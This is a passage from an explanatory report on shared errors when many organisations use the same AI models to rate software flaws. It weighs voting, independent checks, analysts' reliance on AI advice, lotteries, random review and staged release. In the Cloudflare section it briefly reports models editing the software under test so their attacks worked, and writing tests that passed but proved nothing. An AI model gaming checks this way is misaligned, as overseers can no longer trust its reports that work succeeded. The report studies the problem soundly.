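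In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, changing provider helped more than changing prompts, but the benefit depended on which models were combined. Five-program votes that combined OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 69% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. With one pair of weaker models, voting made the results slightly worse. Even the most reliable pair scored 0.97, below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS scored alone. A buyer should compare any proposed vote with its best single member, because weaker members can outvote a model that is right.

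The study didn't include the largest leading models, and the researchers deliberately left out problems that nearly every model solved or failed. Its programming problems were also short and precisely specified. Nogueira and colleagues expect failures to be even less independent in real software, where requirements are often ambiguous.

Using a second provider only partly solves the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI systems can have in common: training data, the base model, the developer's training methods, the tools and prompts around the model, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. A second provider brings different training methods and sometimes a different base model, but the training data usually still overlaps. If both models also get the same report through the same software, they both lack any information the report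 omits.

Ghanem also proposes a way to test a model that checks another's work. An organisation using the checker measures how often it misses the first model's own errors and how often it misses errors planted independently. If it misses 30% of the first model's errors but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the checker is much less useful than its general accuracy suggests. Cloudflare uses one model to find flaws and another to judge them, and describes the second as having entirely different training data. That description is doubtful given the correlations between leading providers' models, and Cloudflare doesn't report this ratio.

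### Training models to err on different cases

An organisation that trains its own models can try to make them err on different cases from the start. *Monoculture Robust Learning* defines joint failure as every model being wrong about the same case, and analyses mathematically how to make this rare while keeping each model accurate.

The simplest way to make shared errors less likely is to train each model on separate data. If a model trained on a random sample has probability q of misjudging a particular case, then k models trained on separate samples all misjudge it with probability qᵏ. If q is 5%, the chance that three models all misjudge the case is one in 8,000. But training three models this way takes three times as much data as training one.

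Retraining on the same data with different random choices is cheaper, and it works if those choices cause the errors. Training often begins from random settings, for example, and a different start may produce a model that gets the case right. The paper proves a guarantee for methods where the answer depends mostly on these random choices and hardly at all on which sample the model happened to get. Let s be the greatest chance that a different sample would change the answer when the random choices stay the same. Then, for at least a fraction 1 − √s of samples, the probability that all k models are wrong is at most

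(2q + √s)ᵏ, provided that q is below one half.

With q at 5%, s at 1% and three models, this limit is 0.8%, which is much weaker than one in 8,000, and it holds for at least 90% of samples. Methods this insensitive to the sample also need a lot of data, so the paper recommends separate samples unless an organisation needs that stability for another reason.

If the amount of data is fixed, an organisation can split it in half and train a model on each half. The two models' joint error then has a better worst-case guarantee than that of one model trained on all the data and used twice. The improvement is modest, and the proof assumes that some rule of the kind being learned is always right. Each model also learns from less data, so it may be less accurate when used alone.

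None of this helps if the data lack the necessary information. Suppose one report in a thousand involves a guest account that undoes a login requirement. A random sample of 1,000 reports has a 37% chance of containing no such case. Every model trained on that sample may then miss the next such case, however often the organisation retrains on it. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 4,600 reports. The paper proves that in the worst case some increase in sample size like this is unavoidable.

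The results cover yes-or-no decisions by models trained on random samples, and the paper reports no experiments. It leaves models built on a common base for later work, although most buyers of language models use such models. Its definition of joint failure suits an applicant who needs one acceptance, or a team that investigates whenever any model raises an alarm. The guarantee doesn't directly apply to a majority vote, which can fail when only two of three models are wrong.

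### Checks that use other evidence

If the report leaves out the guest account, someone could find out about it by installing the program and trying to log in as a guest, or by asking an administrator whether the company has disabled the account. The administrator's answer would also show whether the flaw matters in this network.

Fixed rules cost less to run once written. A short program can calculate a CVSS score from its components without the arithmetic mistakes some models made, but the score will still be wrong if a model chose the wrong components. CISA's catalogue doesn't depend on how a model reads the report, but it covers only flaws attackers have already used. Ghanem points out that such checks restore independence only for the kinds of error they cover. They also fail if the standard they apply is wrong. If the expected answers for the missile program had come from another program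 with the circle mistake, every faulty version would have passed.

Cloudflare combines several of these checks. Ordinary code first confirms that the files named in a flaw report exist. The model that found the flaw must state who the attacker is and supply a working test that runs against the original software. Cloudflare added the last requirement because models sometimes edited the software to make their attacks work. Other models had written tests that worked but proved nothing, so a model's test of its own finding isn't automatically independent evidence. A person must review every repair before it goes into use.

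The company also gave the models optional access to Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known error patterns, but they never used it in a month of runs. An organisation that wants an independent check should therefore run one automatically on every case.

These checks take a lot of work. Cloudflare needed about six weeks to extend the first version of its system to 128 collections of code, and the longest scan took just over 14 hours. Its models have generated more than 25,000 requests for missing tools or test environments. Cloudflare can't say how many flaws the system misses, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in its software. Its account therefore shows that such a system is practical, but not how much the extra checks reduce shared errors.

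### Voting, escalation and veto

An organisation needs a rule for what to do when its sources disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that stopped when their programs disagreed, without determining which was right. The Airbus A310 had two programs for controlling the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected after a short delay and the aircraft relied on backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Both systems had a safe state to fall back on, but a security team may not have one, because a hurried repair can break a working system.

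To compare the main rules, suppose three sources each assess 1,000 flaws, of which 100 are urgent. Each source misses 5 of the urgent flaws, including 3 that all three miss. Each also wrongly labels 10% of the other 900 flaws as urgent, and these false alarms are independent. When a person settles disagreements, that person is wrong 5% of the time, regardless of what the sources said.

| Rule | Urgent flaws missed | False alarms | Flaws sent to a person |
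|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one source | 5 | 90 | 0 |
| Follow the majority | 3.1 | 25 | 0 |
| Treat as urgent if any source says so | 3.0 | 244 | 0 |
| Treat as urgent only if all sources agree | 8.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Send disagreements to a person | 3.3 | 13 | 249 |

Under the third rule, the team makes an urgent repair if any source indicates that one is needed. It misses slightly fewer urgent flaws than under a vote but gets almost ten times as many false alarms. Under the fourth rule, the team makes an urgent repair only if every source indicates that one is needed. False alarms nearly disappear, but the team misses almost three times as many urgent flaws. Sending disagreements to a person reduces false alarms, and the team doesn't miss many more urgent flaws, but the person has to review a quarter of the list.

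Cloudflare treats any finding without a working test as false. This spares its engineers many false reports, but it may discard a real flaw that nobody has the equipment to test. One model's output included a request for a virtual machine running a particular operating system, to confirm an attack. If the rule were strictly applied, that flaw would count as false until somebody provided the machine.

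Every rule in the table misses at least three urgent flaws, because all the sources miss the same three. Catching them takes a source that errs on different cases and has enough authority to change the decision. Suppose the team adds a program test that finds half of the urgent flaws the other three sources miss. As a fourth voter, the test would be outvoted three to one on the flaws that only it finds. Letting it veto a decision to wait would reduce the number of missed urgent flaws from 3.1 to about 1.6. If the test also wrongly flags 2% of harmless flaws, the veto would raise false alarms from 25 to 43.

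Such a veto makes most sense for a source that raises few false alarms and has evidence the others lack. Escalation suits a source whose objections are often right but need interpretation, provided the organisation has staff to handle them. Voting is reasonable for sources that are similarly accurate and are known to make different errors, especially when there is no time to ask anyone.

### When every organisation buys the same ensemble

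Using several sources in one decision doesn't make organisations differ from each other, so companies that all buy the same three-model vote still share its remaining errors. Ghanem makes a similar point about standards for independent checking of software. Two organisations can have separate staff, management and money but still license the same model and miss the same faults.

The two kinds of diversity can be compared under the earlier overload rule, which counts each failure on a report after the first 100 as ten times as harmful. In the example with three sources, each errs on 5% of reports, including 3% on which all three err. If all thousand companies rely on one source, the expected harm is 455 units per report, as before. It falls to 420 if a third of the companies rely on each source, and to 284 if every company uses a majority vote of all three.

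The vote does better here because it corrects most of the errors that the sources don't share, whereas dividing the companies between the sources only limits how many companies make each error. However, the vote requires each company to pay for three sources instead of one. Neither arrangement helps with the 3% of reports on which every company fails.

Those reports account for 273 of the 284 units of expected harm. A further check that catches half of them would reduce the 273 to about 137 if all the companies bought the same one. If each company ran its own check, equally good but with independent errors, the expected harm would be 123. The totals are close, but with the common check, nobody would notice the mistake on 1.5% of reports. With separate checks, about 500 companies would notice the mistake on each of the difficult reports and could warn the others.

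## Keeping local judgement and limiting the spread of a mistake

Many organisations will keep using the same model as everyone else because a second model costs too much or makes the same mistakes. They can still limit the harm from a shared error by basing decisions on more than the model's answer and by finding and correcting mistakes quickly.

### Local facts, priorities and cut-offs

CVSS lets an organisation adjust a public score to its own circumstances. One adjustment records how much confidentiality matters on the affected system. Choosing "high" multiplies the confidentiality weight by 1.5, and "low" halves it. In the guest-account example, this changes the scores as follows:

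| Importance of confidentiality | Correct score | Score if the guest account is missed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Medium (the default) | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| High | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Suppose every company fixes flaws scored 7.0 or more within a week. A law firm that chose "high" for its file server still fixes this flaw in time despite the mistake. A company that keeps only public brochures on its server waits, but it would also have waited with the correct score. The mistake changes the decision only at companies that left the setting at its default.

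Different cut-offs also limit how many companies a mistake affects. If a thousand companies share a cut-off of 7.0, scoring a flaw 6.5 instead of 7.5 delays the repair at all of them. If their cut-offs are spread evenly from 5 to 9, the same error delays it only at the 250 or so whose cut-offs lie between the two scores. Varying the cut-offs doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of delayed repairs. Scoring a flaw 5.5 instead of 6.5 would now delay the repair at about 250 other companies, but at none under the common cut-off. The delays are spread over more flaws, though, with fewer companies affected by the same one, which helps if responders can't cope with a surge.

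Local settings don't help when they depend on a fact the model got wrong. For example, a company may tell the model to treat any flaw as urgent if attackers can use it without a login. The model wrongly classes this flaw as requiring a login, so it doesn't apply the instruction. A rule about something else, such as whether the server is open to the internet, would still work. A list of the accounts enabled on the company's own copy of the program would also work, if the model or a separate check uses it.

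Pymetrics, the hiring company that Bommasani and colleagues studied, trained different models for different employers, but this local tailoring was similarly limited because the models relied largely on the same games.

### Judging before seeing the model's answer

People who check a model's advice may be less independent than they seem, because the advice can influence their own judgement. Suppose two analysts each estimate a flaw's severity and then move part of the way towards the model's estimate. If their own errors and the model's are unrelated and equally large on average, and each analyst gives the model's estimate a weight of w, the correlation between their final errors is

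ρ = w² / [w² + (1 − w)²].

If analysts give the model's advice a weight of one quarter, the correlation between their errors is 0.1. It rises to 0.5 with a weight of one half and 0.9 with three quarters. Taking the advice can be sensible for each analyst, since a weight of one half halves the mean squared error. But a thousand analysts who use that weight are equivalent to only about two independent ones.

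Some experiments suggest that people give AI advice a lot of weight. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-assisted pathology, participants weighted an AI's estimates nearly as heavily as their own independent ones. They moved towards the AI's estimates whether or not these were accurate, especially under time pressure. Participants who reported more professional experience relied on the AI less.

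*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers only simulated the AI, so the results may not apply to radiologists who have used a real product for years and know its weaknesses.

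The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-labelled suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

Evidence from experts doing their usual work is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias (relying too much on automated advice) and four that found none. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. All four of the others used experts on tasks that matched their jobs.

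Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this during a real admissions season at a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models that scored applicants from 1 to 10, and randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw. The models disagreed on 14,305 of the 19,545 applications. In those cases, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

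This is good evidence that officers didn't simply follow the score, but it doesn't rule out some influence. The margin of error allows an effect of about one percentage point, compared with the 4% of these applicants who got in when officers saw the lower score. Officers also had recommendation letters that the models lacked, and no applicant was accepted or rejected on the score alone. A security team with only a short description and a model's rating may behave differently. The experiment also can't detect the effect of an error that both models made, since officers would have seen much the same score either way.

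Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested whether a chatbot had influenced physicians' notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes from assisted consultations from other notes. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for the same kind of influence on forecasters. For 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, it compared the community's forecasts from before November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, with the first ones after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20), but they had also moved towards the actual outcomes. After controlling for those outcomes, the study detected no effect from the models' answers (a coefficient of 0.023, p = 0.36).

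The test was too weak to settle the question, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Detecting one reliably would have taken about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, with much smaller errors than any of the three models. The models in the study were released in 2024 or later, so forecasters in early 2023 could have consulted only older ones, which may have given different answers. The study found that the pattern of human errors across subjects became less like the models' pattern after ChatGPT appeared, but this too could be chance.

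The size of the drift therefore remains uncertain, and probably depends on the people and the task. As a simple precaution, analysts can record a rating and their reason for it before they see the model's answer. If their rating differs from the model's, someone else examines the evidence. Analysts may still change their minds afterwards, but the record preserves the disagreement, so the organisation can later count how often the change was an improvement. Doing this for every flaw would take up much of the time the model was meant to save, so a team could do it for a random sample and for the systems whose loss would do the most harm.

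### The case for lotteries

Some philosophers and computer scientists want to spread errors more evenly by adding chance to decisions. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and Hellman argue that a single employer doesn't wrong an applicant merely by rejecting her for an arbitrary reason, because an employer has no general duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. They think exclusion by many employers at once does require a justification, so the remedy should break the pattern of repeated rejection, even if nobody can remove the underlying errors.

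They give an example in which ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model picks all of them except Juan, and an equally accurate one picks all of them except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, they all reject Juan. If each employer instead chooses between the two models at random, the chance that ten employers all reject him is one in 1,024. The same is true for Alice, and no employer has to use a less accurate model.

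*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) adds a fairness argument from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of surviving with it are 51% and 49%. Always choosing the first patient gives the second no chance, although her claim is almost as strong. Broome would hold a lottery in which each patient's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim.

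The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery can itself be very unfair. If one patient had a 99% chance of survival and another had a 1% chance, few people would think it fair for the second to win. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery. With 250 places for 1,000 people, the strongest 125 would get places outright, and the next 250 would enter a weighted draw for the remaining 125.

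They tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people, where the aim was to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. The partial lottery reduced the share of places that went to such people by just 0.8%. In a separate simulation, a lottery that reduced expected benefit by about 2% also reduced the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers.

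A lottery can also focus on the people the model is least certain about. Jain and colleagues retrained a model 11 times on different random samples of the data. They gave places to everyone all 11 versions chose and held a draw among those only some versions chose. With one type of model, this reduced the benefit by 0.2%, compared with 0.6% for a draw of the same size around the cut-off. However, the Swiss data also included people whom every version misjudged with high confidence. A draw based on disagreement can't help them, and identical deployments would all make these same errors.

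*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that some research funders already use lotteries after peer review, often to break ties, and calls the current procedures ad hoc. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes a rule under which the chance of selection rises linearly with the score, up to 100%, so a small change in one review can't turn a certain rejection into a certain award.

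Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires giving weaker claims a chance when people's claims are unequal. They note that Broome doesn't argue for this and only finds the alternative implausible. Perhaps a job should go to the best candidate. They also note that if fair chances would be 90% and 10%, a system that gives 100% and 0% comes closer than one that gives 50% each. That is a good objection to variety that arises by accident, but a weighted lottery could give exactly 90% and 10%.

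The dispute depends partly on what is being allocated. One applicant can get ten interviews, so a lottery for interviews can reduce the number of people who get none. A lottery for full-time jobs mostly changes who goes without, since nobody can take ten of them. Jain and colleagues also exclude criminal trials, where each defendant is entitled to an accurate verdict whatever happens to the others.

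### Random review of flaws ranked low

The argument from fairness doesn't apply to software flaws, because a flaw has no claim to be repaired. Chance could still be useful if it kept a thousand companies from all making the same mistake, but small random changes to the scores would rarely prevent this. Suppose the correct score for a flaw is 7.5, the model gives it 6.5, and each company adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.2, then promptly fixes any flaw that scores at least 7. The score would reach 7 only 0.6% of the time, so about six of the thousand companies would fix the flaw promptly.

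More variation causes new mistakes. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of companies would promptly fix the flaw wrongly scored 6.5, but about 16% would also delay fixing a flaw correctly scored 7.5. If most scores are correct, the variation does more harm than good. It also almost never helps when the model has scored a serious flaw 2.

Random review can catch a misrated flaw however low its score is. Creel and Hellman mention evaluating a random selection of decisions by a different method, and a security team can do the same with the flaws it has put off. Suppose each of a thousand companies has put off 900 flaws, including the misrated one, and reviews nine of them at random. On average, ten companies will look at the misrated flaw, and the chance that none will is about one in 23,000. If each reviewer has an independent 50% chance of recognising the mistake, the chance that nobody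 finds it is about 0.7%.

In this example, about five companies find the mistake, and only they are protected unless they report it. If they do, the other 995 can benefit too, with each company having made only nine checks.

Reviewers will also raise false alarms. Suppose they wrongly flag 2% of the harmless flaws they check. With ten reviews per flaw, about 163 of 900 harmless flaws would get at least one flag. If companies act only when two reviewers independently flag the same flaw, the number falls to about 16, and a real mistake still has a 96% chance of getting the two flags it needs.

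These figures assume that each company draws its own sample. If the vendor's software picks the same nine flaws for everyone, the chance that anybody reviews the misrated flaw falls to 1%. The reviewers also need evidence other than what the model used, or all ten may miss the guest account too.

### Staged release and what CrowdStrike changed

A provider can limit the spread of a new mistake by releasing an update to a few customers first. CrowdStrike did not do this on 19 July 2024, when it sent out a file of new rules for detecting attacks to its Falcon program. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. The rules used 21 inputs but Falcon supplied only 20, so Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the faulty file through.

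The 8.5 million machines that crashed were less than 1% of those running Windows, but they included many at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike soon withdrew the file, which protected machines that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair those that crashed every time they restarted. Technicians had to delete the file from many of them by hand.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It sent detection rules to everybody at once because the rules had to keep up with new attacks. In a review published that August, the company said it would also release rules in stages, give customers more control over when they arrived, and test them more thoroughly. If the file had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would probably have noticed within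 minutes.

A small trial like this may not reveal a bad judgement. Suppose a provider gives a new version of its model to ten of its thousand customers for a week, and the new version misses the guest account. The ten companies put off a repair, but their machines keep running and nobody complains. The provider then gives the new version to the other 990. An attack might eventually reveal the mistake, but probably long after the trial.

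A staged release of a model therefore needs an active search for errors. The provider can run the old and new versions on the same reports and have someone investigate the differences. If the versions disagree on 1% of reports, comparing them on 300 reports gives a 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the provider also needs cases with trustworthy answers.

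Going back to the old version doesn't undo decisions that customers have already made. Each customer needs a record of which version judged each flaw, so it can find and reconsider the repairs it put off. Some decisions can't be reversed, such as sending a user's location to a data broker.

Staging also delays good updates. If the old version has a dangerous error and the new one corrects it, a week-long trial leaves 990 customers exposed to the error for another week. A provider might reasonably shorten the trial for an urgent correction, but that update should then change as little else as possible.

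### One correction for everyone

The greatest advantage of a shared model is that a single correction can reach every customer. If a thousand analysts misunderstood guest accounts, someone would have to retrain each of them. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend directly on one algorithm's ranking than when they result from many algorithms interacting.

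How much this helps depends on how quickly somebody finds the mistake. Suppose a model shared by a thousand organisations misjudges 5% of reports, and the provider corrects each mistake after three days. This leaves an average of 150 organisation-days of exposure per report. A thousand analysts with the same error rate who never compare notes, and whose mistakes last until maintenance on day 30, leave 1,500, so the shared model is safer than they are. But it is more dangerous than analysts who compare notes and correct their mistakes within a day, since they leave only 50.

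The hard part is detecting the mistake. Creel and Hellman observe that a system that could automatically identify misclassified applicants would not have misclassified them. The provider therefore has to learn about the error from something outside the model, such as a random review, a customer's complaint or an attack.

A correction can also introduce a new error. If the provider tells the model to assume that every program has a working guest account, the model will rate many harmless flaws as urgent, and every customer will receive those ratings. The provider should test the change on old cases that the model got right as well as on the one it got wrong. The correction reaches only customers who use the updated version, and it helps with past decisions only if those customers ask about the flaws again.

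### Who can see across organisations

A single company can't tell from its own records whether others have made the same mistake. The model's provider is best placed to find out, because it can see when hundreds of customers ask about the same flaw and get the same answer. But contracts may restrict what it can read, and it may not learn which flaws attackers later used. It may also be reluctant to publicise its own mistakes.

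Regulators can demand information that companies wouldn't volunteer. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors use these registers to identify suppliers that much of the financial system depends on. The registers could also show that many banks rely on one AI provider, but not that its model had given them all the same wrong answer.

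Information sharing and analysis centres, which already pass warnings about attacks between companies in the same industry, could also collect reports of bad advice from models and remove the name of the company that followed it. A useful report would include the case, the model and its version, the wrong answer, and the evidence that showed it was wrong.

The main legal duties to report apply only after something more serious has happened. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption to critical infrastructure. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required software makers to give warning within 24 hours of learning that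 attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products.

The maker of the file-transfer program would therefore have to report an attack that used the guest account. But these laws wouldn't require the companies whose random reviews found the wrong rating to tell anyone before an attack. Customers could fill this gap in their contracts by agreeing to report such errors to the provider if the provider agrees to warn everyone who received the same answer.
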